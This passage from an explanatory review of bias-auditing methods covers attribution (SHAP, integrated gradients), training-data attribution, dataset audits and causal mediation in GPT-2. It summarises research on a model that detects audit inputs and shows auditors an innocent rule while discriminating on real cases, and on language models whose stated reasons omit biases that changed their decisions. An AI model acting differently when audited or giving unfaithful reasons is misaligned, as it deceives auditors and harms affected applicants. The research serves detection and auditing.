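| Nothing | 65 | 53 | −12 | 1/3 |
| Income | 63 | 51 | −12 | 1/6 |
| Missed payments | 60 | 42 | −18 | 1/6 |
| Both | 58 | 40 | −18 | 1/3 |

The weighted total is −15. The same calculation gives −8 for missed payments and −2 for income, and the three shares add up to −25. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other way of dividing the output into one share per input has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when a change to the model makes that input matter more. In practice, SHAP averages over many reference cases and estimates the sum from a sample of the sets, because the number of sets doubles with each added input.

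The third method, integrated gradients, is meant for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. Their method moves in a straight line from a reference case r to the actual case x and adds up the effect of each input along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

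For the loan model, this again gives −2, −8 and −15. To calculate these numbers, the program has to treat "lives in North" as a number that can take values between 0 and 1, although each applicant either lives in North or does not.

### What the postcode score leaves open

Postcode is therefore the largest cause of the low score. Suppose that 70% of applicants from North belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10% elsewhere, and that the model never sees ethnicity. The model could have come to subtract those points in at least two ways. North may have lost its main employer, so that residents of every ethnicity default more often. Or the lender's staff may have recorded late payments as defaults more readily when the customer belonged to the minority, and the model then learned that postcode predicts those records. The explanation assigns −15 to postcode in both cases, because that value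 is calculated only from the model, the applicant and the reference case. To tell the two apart, an auditor could compare the recorded defaults of minority and other borrowers within North, and check them against actual payments.

An attribution measures how much an input affects the decision, but not how much it reveals about the protected attribute. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (2018) measures both. In a model trained on data about American communities and crime, it found a proxy for race made up of 58 of the 90 inputs. The combination's association with race was 0.85, compared with at most 0.73 for any single input. A list of attributions would spread this proxy over 58 rows, none of which might look suspicious.

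Attributions are also unstable when two inputs carry nearly the same information. According to *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), retraining a model on the same data from a different random start may move postcode from third to eighth in the ranking of inputs and raise income to third. For such pairs of inputs, whether a SHAP audit of a single model reports a proxy is close to a coin flip. The two models may really differ, in which case each explanation is accurate for its own model but provides little evidence about the lender's data or training method. The paper proposes training many models and combining their attributions. If the protected attribute is itself an input, SHAP can split the attribution between it and its proxies, which *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) calls "socially misleading about the true source of discrimination".

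### Models with a planted defect

Early tests with people were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterward, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But snow is easy to see, and nearly half of the students had thought of it without the explanations.

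Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how well explanations work when people don't know what to look for. In each of three collections (hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs), they altered the training pictures of one class only, such as the hands of children before puberty. They added a hospital tag or a striped pattern, or blurred the background. They then checked whether each model relied on this signal by adding it to pictures from other classes. A model counted as defective if its answer switched to the altered class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

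The team tried three types of explanation on these models. The first was attribution, using four methods that included integrated gradients but not LIME or SHAP. The second was concept testing, in which the user collects example pictures of a concept, such as "hospital tag", and measures how strongly the concept pushes the output towards a class. The third was influence functions, which rank training examples by their effect on a prediction.

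To compare attributions, the researchers measured the similarity between two explanation images on a scale where 1 means identical. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the ranges across the four methods for the hand X-rays.

| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Defective model's explanation of a picture with the signal, against the correct explanation | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
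| Defective against sound model, on pictures without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Defective against sound model, on pictures with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

The methods therefore found the tag when someone gave them a picture that contained it, but they mostly failed to find the blur. They also produced false alarms. On tagged pictures, the sound models' explanations scored 0.46 to 0.61 in similarity to an explanation that highlights only the tag, so an auditor could easily have rejected a model that ignored the tag. Concept tests raised no such false alarms, but they missed the blur and detected the tag and the stripes only when the user had thought to test for them. Influence functions ranked more training pictures containing the signal near the top for defective models than for sound ones, but a user would notice this only if they started from a picture that contained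 the signal.

The researchers then recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. Each participant rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group, but not the other, that the model might rely on irrelevant signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Model and participants | No explanation | Attribution | Concept test | Influence functions |
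|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective, uninformed | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Defective, informed | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Sound, uninformed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Sound, informed | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made people somewhat more doubtful about the defective models, but uninformed participants did not clearly reject those models with any method. The only median below the midpoint came from informed participants who had concept tests.

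The similarity scores also suggest that the explanations contained more than people could see. On ordinary hand X-rays without the tag, explanations from defective and sound models were only weakly similar for three of the four attribution methods, with scores of 0.35 to 0.39. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, followed this up with pictures of simple shapes. For each planted signal, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not. They then used 70 models of each kind to train another classifier to tell which kind had produced an explanation, and tested it on the other 30 of each kind.

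With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of shapes and about 99% or more on the other, compared with 50% for guessing. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influential training examples and 57% to 74% with concepts. On the second set of shapes, integrated gradients worked almost perfectly even for pictures that had no planted signal and came from unaffected classes, where a person would see nothing unusual. The explanations therefore carry information about the defect, but an auditor can't yet use it in this way, because training the classifier took dozens of models with the same known defect. An auditor usually has one model and doesn't know whether it has a defect.

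### Innocent explanations for a discriminatory model

A developer who wants to hide a bias can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial cases, many of which look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) trained a detector to recognise the artificial cases and built a model that applied a discriminatory rule to cases that looked real and a harmless rule to the rest.

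In their version for the COMPAS data, the discriminatory rule predicted that every Black defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. The harmless rule used an invented input unrelated to race. LIME ranked the invented input first for every defendant in the test set. In one explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to 0. The method worked less well against SHAP, which ranked the invented input first for 84% of defendants. When the harmless rule used two invented inputs, race lost first place in only 67% of cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's shares add up to the output, which tends to spread them over several inputs.

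The deception has limits. The COMPAS model built to fool SHAP followed the discriminatory rule for only 91% of real defendants, while the one built to fool LIME followed it for all of them. A model designed to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, so the developer has to know which method the auditor will use. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack. A simpler check is to compare real decisions by race, because the model has to discriminate in those decisions for the bias to have any effect. A paired test should work too, as long as the altered files still look real to the detector.

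### The impossibility theorems

Even without deception, some explanation methods can't be relied on to show how a small change to an input would affect the output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the inputs add up to the difference between the output for the case and the average output for the reference cases. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects of its inputs, each input's share depends only on its own effect. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the model is flexible enough to respond differently to an input across different ranges of its values, as neural networks are, and that some reference cases lie outside the range of small changes in question.

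Suppose income is a model's only input. The applicant earns £28,000 and scores 40, and the reference person earns £40,000 and scores 60. A complete method must attribute the whole difference, −20, to income. In one model, the score rises steadily between the two incomes. In another, it falls until income reaches £30,000 and then climbs steeply to 60. Both models get the same explanation, but a £1,000 raise would increase the applicant's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

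Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any two patterns of behaviour near a case, such as rising and falling, there are models that follow each pattern and have identical attributions. No rule that uses only the attribution can tell them apart. For any such rule, the guaranteed chances of recognising each pattern add up to at most 1, which is no better than a coin flip.

This result concerns the worst case, and real training might produce models that are easier to explain. The researchers therefore trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the input affected the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images.

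The theorem has several limits. If the model is linear, the standard methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the change to an input is extremely small, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. An auditor can also always run the model many times. For ten inputs and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a relevant sensitivity more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The proof is also written for inputs that vary continuously. For a yes-or-no input such as "lives in North", an auditor needs only two runs to see the effect on a given applicant.

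Scoring groups of inputs may be another solution. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that single-input scores can fail even for very simple functions when some inputs are correlated, and that group scores can succeed. Group scores would suit a proxy spread over 58 inputs, although someone still has to decide which inputs to group.

### A language model's own reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it gives a decision. This text is easy to read, but it is a faithful explanation only if it mentions the factors that changed the decision. Researchers can check this with a paired test, in which they change one detail, such as an applicant's religion, and compare the decisions and the stated reasons. If the decision changes and neither answer mentions religion, the stated reasons omit a factor that affected the decision.

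Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this check in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. One language model reads a sample of applications, suggests factors that might matter, and writes two versions of each application, one with the factor and one without. The model under test decides on both. The researchers count a factor as an unmentioned bias if it pushes decisions in one direction more often than chance would explain, after a correction for the number of factors tested, and if the model cites it as a reason in no more than 30% of the pairs in which the decision changed.

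They tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions, and found biases in all of them that the models' explanations didn't mention. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed when the applicant's religion did. In one pair, it called the debt-to-income ratio a decisive problem for one applicant, but said good credit outweighed the same ratio for the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who read only that applicant's file.

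Most of the unmentioned effects were between 2 and 6 percentage points. All those involving sex favoured women, and all those involving race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Karvonen and Marks (2025) had found larger effects by hand on the same résumés. Some of the new findings did not directly involve protected attributes. Two Gemma models favoured formally written loan applications, and QwQ-32B favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish. The test doesn't show whether such a preference is a proxy for a protected attribute, a legitimate reason or neither.

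On loan decisions, QwQ-32B, which was trained to reason at length, had as many unmentioned biases as a related model without that training. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models. For one factor related to race, it did so in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But it sometimes added that the detail was irrelevant, and the test still counts that as a mention. A model would therefore pass if it named an applicant's ethnicity, called it irrelevant and was still influenced by it.

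The test has other weaknesses. The hiring task covered only software engineering, and some altered applications may have differed in more than the intended factor, although a quality check removed 42% of the suggested factors. When the researchers used instructions to plant secret biases in a model, the test found 85% of them, so it probably misses some real biases too.

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in the reasoning and final answers of five models. The correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the answers was generally below 0.6. At 0.6, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other. Biased reasoning is therefore a warning sign, but its absence is weak evidence that the decisions are fair.

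### Checking a named suspicion

Explanation methods are most useful when an auditor already suspects a specific problem. Adebayo and colleagues advise choosing a case that contains the suspected signal and explaining the output that the signal should favour. A hospital that suspects its tags should look at tagged X-rays and at the diagnosis that usually goes with the tag. Because a model that doesn't rely on the tag can produce the same explanation image, the hospital should then cover the tag and run the model again. When the inputs are words or entries on a form, an explanation can also lead auditors to suspect a problem they hadn't considered, as LIME did with "Posting".

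The lender's suspicion might come from an existing list. According to *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, institutions that screen their inputs for proxies often keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". If postcode is on the yellow list, attributions for a few thousand applicants, taken from several retrained versions of the model, would show where it matters most. Changing the postcode on real applications would confirm how many points the model subtracts for it. To find out why the model learned to subtract those points, the lender would have to go back to the loans it used for training.

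## Tracing bias to the training data

A lender whose model subtracts points for a postcode can look for the past loans that produced the penalty. To test one loan, it could delete that loan from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the penalty changed. Testing each of a million loans this way would take a million training runs. Researchers have therefore developed training data attribution methods, which estimate each example's effect without a separate training run for each one.

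### The effect of one example

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a tool from statistics to machine learning. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test case, a number that measures the model's error, would change if one training example counted slightly more. For a training example z and a test case t, the formula is:

I(z, t) = −∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

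- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the training example's loss. It describes how the error on z changes as each weight changes, and so which way z pulls the weights. It is usually large when the model fits z badly, so a mislabelled example can have a lot of influence.
- H is the curvature matrix, which describes how sharply the total training error rises when the weights move away from their trained values. Its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimate larger where the other examples do little to hold the weights in place.
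- ∇L(t) is the gradient of the test loss, which converts the shift in the weights into a change in the error on t.

Removing one of n examples reduces its share of the total by 1/n, so the test loss changes by about −I/n. Suppose a model has a single weight, its predicted default rate for the district called North, and its loss is half the squared difference between prediction and outcome. Four of the ten training loans appear in the records as defaults, so the model predicts 0.4. The curvature is 1. The gradient is 0.4 for a test borrower who repaid and 0.4 − 1 = −0.6 for a training loan recorded as a default. That loan's influence is therefore −0.4 × 1 × (−0.6) = 0.24, and removing it should lower the test loss by 0.024. Retraining on the other nine loans lowers it by 0.0244. (All the numbers are invented.)

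To study a group's errors, an auditor averages ∇L(t) over that group's test cases. The training examples with the highest influence are then the ones estimated to raise the group's error the most.

Koh and Liang checked the formula on pictures of handwritten digits. They took the 500 training pictures with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit and retrained a simple classifier without each one in turn. The actual effects closely matched the estimates. But the derivation assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it, which is generally untrue of neural networks. For neural networks, they used an approximation and found that it still gave useful information.

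### Predicting a model from its training set

Another method measures the effect of the data by training many models. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained each model on a random subset of the data and recorded its output for one test case. They then fitted a weighted sum that predicts the output from a list of which examples were in the subset:

predicted output = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

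Here sᵢ is 1 if example i was in the subset and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the estimated effect of including it. The result describes the training process as a whole, because every model in the pool had a different training run. This avoids some of the instability in explanations of a single model.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 image classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training pictures. Their machine, with eight graphics processors, could train 40,000 of these small models a day, so the full set takes about a week. The weighted sums predicted the average outputs of classifiers trained on new random halves with a correlation above 0.99. They also found that, for half of the test pictures, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training pictures was enough to make the answer wrong, as was mislabelling 35.

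### Removing the examples that harm the worst-served group

*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to reduce bias. The goal is to improve worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy on the group where it is least accurate. The method has five steps.

1. Train a model on all the data and measure its loss for each group in a smaller validation set. Only the validation set needs group labels.
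2. Estimate how each training example affects the model's confidence in the correct answer for each validation case, and average the effects within each group. Jain and colleagues used TRAK, a cheaper substitute for full datamodels that combines gradients from 100 models.
3. Combine the group averages into one score per training example, giving each group a weight proportional to e^loss, so that the worst-served group counts most.
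4. Remove every training example with a negative score.
5. Retrain the model from scratch on the remaining data and measure worst-group accuracy on new cases.

Suppose the loss is 1.2 for older women and 0.2 for older men, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. A training picture with an effect of −0.02 on the women and +0.03 on the men gets a score of about −0.007, so the method removes the picture even though it helps the men more than it harms the women.

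The team tested D3M on four datasets in which one feature misleadingly predicts the label. In CelebA-Age, the task is to tell young celebrities from old ones, but most of the young people in the training pictures are women and most of the old people are men. In CelebA-Blond, 94% of the people labelled blond are women. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and negation words are more common when the two sentences contradict each other.

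| Worst-group accuracy after training on | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 56.7% | 45.9% | 57.9% | 67.2% |
| Groups cut to equal size | 68.5% | 88.3% | 85.5% | 67.8% |
| Data selected by D3M | 75.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 76.0% |
| Data selected by D3M, with guessed groups | 76.0% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 75.0% |

CelebA-Age has 40,000 training pictures of young women and old men and 10,000 of old women and young men. Balancing the two sets means discarding 30,000 pictures, whereas D3M needed to remove only about 10,000. The paper's introduction gives a smaller difference, a factor of 2.4. Balancing also requires a group label for every training picture. On CelebA-Age, a variant that reweights the groups instead of discarding pictures matched D3M's accuracy, but it requires those labels too.

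Many of the removed pictures shared features, and those with the lowest scores included people labelled "young" with grey hair and people labelled "old" with bushy eyebrows. Many of these labels were wrong; some of the "grey" hair, for instance, was platinum blond. When the team excluded all pictures in the five worst categories and retrained, worst-group accuracy rose from 56.7% to 68.4%. That is less than D3M achieved, but a person can read and question a list of five categories more easily than a list of 10,000 pictures.

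For the last row of the table, the team had no group labels. They looked for validation cases that depended on different training examples from the rest and treated those cases as a group. In ImageNet, this separated pictures of tench (a fish) that included people from those that didn't. For MultiNLI, someone still had to choose which pattern in the attributions to use.

*Learning to Split for Automatic Bias Detection* (Bao and Barzilay, 2022) finds unlabelled groups by using one network to repeatedly divide the data in two, searching for a division where a second network trained on one part fails on the other. On MultiNLI, the second network's accuracy on the held-out part was 79.4% with a random division and 27.8% with the first network's division. An auditor then has to work out what the difficult cases have in common.

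### Why retraining is the decisive check

An attribution score is a prediction about a training run that has not taken place, and retraining without the suspected examples tests it. If the group's accuracy rises more than it does when the auditor removes the same number of examples at random, the suspected examples contributed to the bias. Jain and colleagues ran this comparison on CelebA-Age, and D3M did better than random removal. Without such a test, a ranking of training examples identifies only possible sources of the bias. In the dog-breed experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw such rankings did not clearly reject defective models.

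Even if removing examples narrows the gap, those examples were not necessarily wrong. A correctly labelled picture of an old man can strengthen the association between age and sex because there are many others like it. The removed examples were not necessarily the only source of the bias either, since balancing the data removes a different set of pictures and also narrows the gap.

### Where tracing fails

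The methods estimate a group's effect by adding up the effects of its individual examples, but real effects often aren't additive. As *DsDm* (2024) notes, a linear datamodel gives each example a fixed effect regardless of what else is in the training set. In the loan example, removing one recorded default should lower the test loss by 0.024, so removing all four should lower it by 0.096, which is more than the original loss of 0.08. Duplicates cause the opposite error because removing either copy of a record changes little while the other remains, so both look harmless. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (2019) extends the formula to whole groups of examples.

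A second difficulty arises when the data behind a behaviour is scattered in small amounts across the training set. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) studied toxic language, which is a different problem from unequal treatment but raises the same question about tracing. They trained a small language model on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of web text, ranked the training examples by their influence on toxic output, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Removing up to 10% of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but also made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

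Influence functions could find a source of the toxicity in the training data, but deleting the top-ranked documents was a poor way to remove it. Coalson and colleagues suggest that whole documents were too coarse a unit, because influential documents contain many harmless words and the remaining documents still contain toxic passages. They did much better by scoring individual tokens, subtracting each token's influence on harmless text, and penalising the model during training for predicting the worst 2% of tokens. This cut toxicity by up to tenfold.

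Wrong labels are even harder to trace when they occur throughout the data. A few loans mislabelled by a lender's staff could stand out because they would fit the general pattern badly. But if staff had recorded late payments by minority borrowers as defaults for years, those labels would be the general pattern and wouldn't stand out. In the extreme case of the hospital score that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, every label was a patient's cost, so there was no subset of bad records to remove. D3M would also have failed at its first step if the validation set had used the same label, because the score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients.

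### Cost and disagreement at the scale of language models

Nobody can train 300,000 copies of a large language model, so tracing must rely on approximations. Coalson and colleagues report that scoring one billion tokens with a model of about a billion weights takes 145 hours on a single advanced graphics processor. Using a smaller model as a stand-in, along with other shortcuts, reduced this to 7.5 hours. At that rate, a trillion tokens would still take 7,500 hours, though many processors could share the work. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) supports using stand-ins, finding that training data affects small and large models in consistent ways.

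*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) traces a given output to training data by adjusting one copy of the model towards that output and another away from it, then comparing the two copies' losses on the training data. This avoids computing a gradient for every training example. The results agreed strongly with those from models retrained from scratch.

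Different methods can also point to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) finds that relying on one type of method may give an incomplete picture, and warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make. A company accused of training on biased text could do this. An auditor can guard against it by asking for results from several methods and, where possible, a retraining test.

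### Tracing gender bias in language models

Some researchers have tried to trace gender bias in language models more simply, by counting associations in the training text and comparing them with the model's output. This requires open training data, so researchers often study OLMo, a family of models whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the data. *How far can bias go?* (2024) measured how often text in OLMo's pretraining data linked occupations with men or women. These proportions correlated strongly with those in the output of the base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining. But in every occupation, the proportion of women was lower in the model's output than in the data.

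In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification*, Udagawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a tool that finds passages mentioning a protected attribute, then classifies how favourably they describe the people concerned. The team applied it to Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining.

The link between counts and behaviour is weaker after pretraining. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) tested a newer model, OLMo 3, as a base model and after each of three later stages: fine-tuning on instructions and answers, training on preferred and rejected answers, and training on tasks that a program can check. Each version wrote stories about people in 15 occupations without being told their sex, and a second model classified the sex of the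 main character.

| Stage | Odds of a female character, relative to the base model | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and answers | 2.31 | 1.72–3.11 |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 2.77 | 1.65–4.65 |
| Checkable tasks | 3.14 | 2.14–4.62 |

If the base model wrote about a woman half the time, a model with odds of 3.14 would do so about 76% of the time. The intervals for the three later stages overlap heavily, so the steady rise between them is less certain than the difference from the base model. Occupational stereotypes remained, with carpenters still almost always men and secretaries usually women.

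Gadhia and colleagues then examined the roughly 2.1 million instruction-and-answer pairs used for fine-tuning. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither figure explains why the odds of a female character more than doubled at that stage. Word counts can miss a small set of influential stories, or a general style of answering that changes how the model uses associations from pretraining. The researchers ruled out a simple explanation but did not find the source, because they did not retrain the model on altered data. Since the data and the intermediate models are public, another team could, for example, repeat the fine-tuning without the fictional stories and see whether the shift disappears.

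*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is distinctively valuable as explanation, and that the examples with the most past influence are not necessarily the best ones to train on next. A ranking of training examples by influence is likewise most useful to an auditor when it suggests a cause to test.

### Auditing a dataset before any model exists

Developers can look for some sources of bias before they train a decision model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration built for this purpose. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, 2026) reports that the journal npj Digital Medicine published the tool.

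G-AUDIT measures the utility and detectability of each recorded attribute, such as a patient's sex or the clinic that took a picture. Utility is based on mutual information, H(Y) − H(Y|A), the amount by which knowing attribute A reduces uncertainty about label Y. Detectability is how well a small model can recover the attribute from the input. An attribute that scores high on both could become a shortcut. If a disease affects a picture's appearance, G-AUDIT trains a separate small model for each diagnosis to avoid counting signs of the disease as signs of the attribute.

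The team applied it to a collection of 25,331 skin pictures, in which the task is to tell malignant growths from benign ones.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

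The highest risks came from how the clinics collected the pictures. Image size probably reflects the camera or clinic, and the small models could recover the original size even after the team had resized every picture to match. ICT&health gives the example of one clinic that treats mostly high-risk patients and another that is a general practice. If the clinics use different cameras, and one often places a ruler beside the growth, a model can learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which describes a forerunner of the tool, had already ranked the source of the pictures as a higher risk than skin tone or rulers in another collection of skin pictures. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* reports that a model that had linked doctors' skin markings with malignancy produced 40% more false positives on marked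 pictures.

To find out how much a utility of 0.05 could matter, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark with about the same utility to the pictures, trained models on them and reversed the link between mark and diagnosis in the test set. The models' AUC, the chance that a malignant growth scores higher than a benign one, fell by about 0.2. This is a worst case, since the mark was perfectly visible and real links between camera and disease seldom reverse completely.

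In 5,201 passages from medical records, used to train models to recognise stigmatising descriptions of patients, the doctor's specialty had higher utility than the patient's race or sex in two of three tasks. A model that relied on specialty could still make more mistakes about women and Black patients, because all the gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an absent temperature reading, which may reflect how staff worked more than how ill the patient was.

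G-AUDIT can assess only attributes that someone recorded, and a clinician must decide whether a high-risk attribute is a shortcut or a legitimate medical sign. It also treats the labels as correct, so it could not have shown that cost was a poor measure of illness. The zero for skin colour means that it does not predict the diagnosis in this collection, but a model may still be less accurate on dark skin if the collection contains few examples of it. To find out whether a model trained on the skin pictures relies on which camera took them, a developer would have to train one and test it on pictures from a different camera. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) examines health datasets with learning curves, which show how performance changes as the training data grows.

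## Tracing bias inside the network

Testing a model on pictures from a different camera can show that it relies on the camera, but not which parts of the network are responsible. To find those parts, researchers have to examine the network itself. If they have the weights, they can record the activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, and overwrite any of them during a run.

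Most of this research concerns language models. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts that researchers examine. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and neurons respond to patterns in the list at a single token. The smallest original version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

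### Information that a network has but does not use

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. To check a hiring network for information about applicants' sex, they run the network on résumés from men and women and save the activations at one layer. They then train the probe to predict each applicant's sex from those activations and test it on new résumés. If the probe is accurate, that layer contains information about sex. G-AUDIT's detectability score comes from a similar test on the inputs.

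A probe can't show whether a network uses the information the probe reads. Suppose two hiring networks each compute an applicant's years of experience and sex, with sex coded as 1 for women and 0 for men. The first network's score is 40 + 3 × experience. The second network's score is 40 + 3 × experience − 4 × sex. A probe would read sex perfectly from both networks, but only the second lowers women's scores, by 4 points.

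A real network can carry information that it doesn't use for the task being studied. Sex may be correlated with something else the network needs, or the network may use it only for another task, such as choosing a pronoun. A powerful probe may also compute a concept that the network itself never computes. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats probe results as correlations.

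To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. In activation patching, they run the network on two inputs, copy one part's activations from one run into the other, and measure the effect on the output. Copying the second number from a man's run into a woman's leaves her score unchanged in the first network and raises it by 4 points in the second.

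### The nurse and the man

Vig and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in language models. They used causal mediation analysis, a statistical method that separates direct from indirect effects. In the invented hiring firm, part of the effect of sex passed through work experience. In a language model, a change in wording takes the place of sex, and an attention head or neuron takes the place of work experience.

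1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of the next word. One version of GPT-2 gave "he" 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Replace "nurse" with "man" and run it again. The probabilities were now 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
3. Save the activations of one part, z, from the second run.
4. Run the nurse sentence again, but overwrite that part with the saved values. Any change in the ratio has passed through that part.

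If y is the ratio of "he" to "she", the effects are:

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

indirect effect through z = y(nurse, with z from the man run) / y(nurse) − 1

Vig and colleagues measured the direct effect with the opposite swap, giving the model "man" but keeping z at its value from the nurse sentence. They averaged the effects over 2,873 sentences made from 17 templates and 169 professions. For stereotypically male professions such as "doctor", they changed the word to "woman" and inverted the ratio.

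This test mixes bias with ordinary knowledge of English. If the model had treated "nurse" as neutral, with a ratio of 1, changing the word to "man" would still have given a total effect of about 12. The parts with the largest indirect effects may therefore carry the plain meaning of "man" as well as the stereotype about nurses.

A second test avoids most of this problem. After "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", the continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" suggests that she is the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" should make little difference unless the model associates the two jobs with different sexes. In the smallest original GPT-2, swapping the attention patterns of 10 heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads the search selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the network. The heads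 also worked largely independently, since the sum of their separate effects was within about 11% of the effect of swapping them all together across five sizes of GPT-2.

The neurons gave a different result on the profession sentences. Swapping about 4% of them had as much effect as swapping them all, and more than half of these were in the first layer or in the initial lists of numbers that represent the words. But swapping all the neurons together had an effect of 112, while their separate effects added up to only 4. An auditor who tested neurons one at a time would have missed almost all of the effect.

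A copy of the network with random weights had a total effect of only 0.12 on these sentences, so the effect came from training. In the pronoun test, larger models generally showed larger effects, from 0.25 in the smallest original GPT-2 to 1.05 in the largest. These two figures leave out sentences with negative or very small effects, and including those sentences lowers them to about 0.12 and 0.66.

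### Features ranked by correlation or by attribution

The usual view, which Zhang and colleagues set out, is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers dispute how common this is. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that they train to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features:

activations ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

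Each f is a feature's direction in the space of activations, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training keeps most of the a's at zero, so only a few features are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, which researchers identify from the texts in which the feature is most active.

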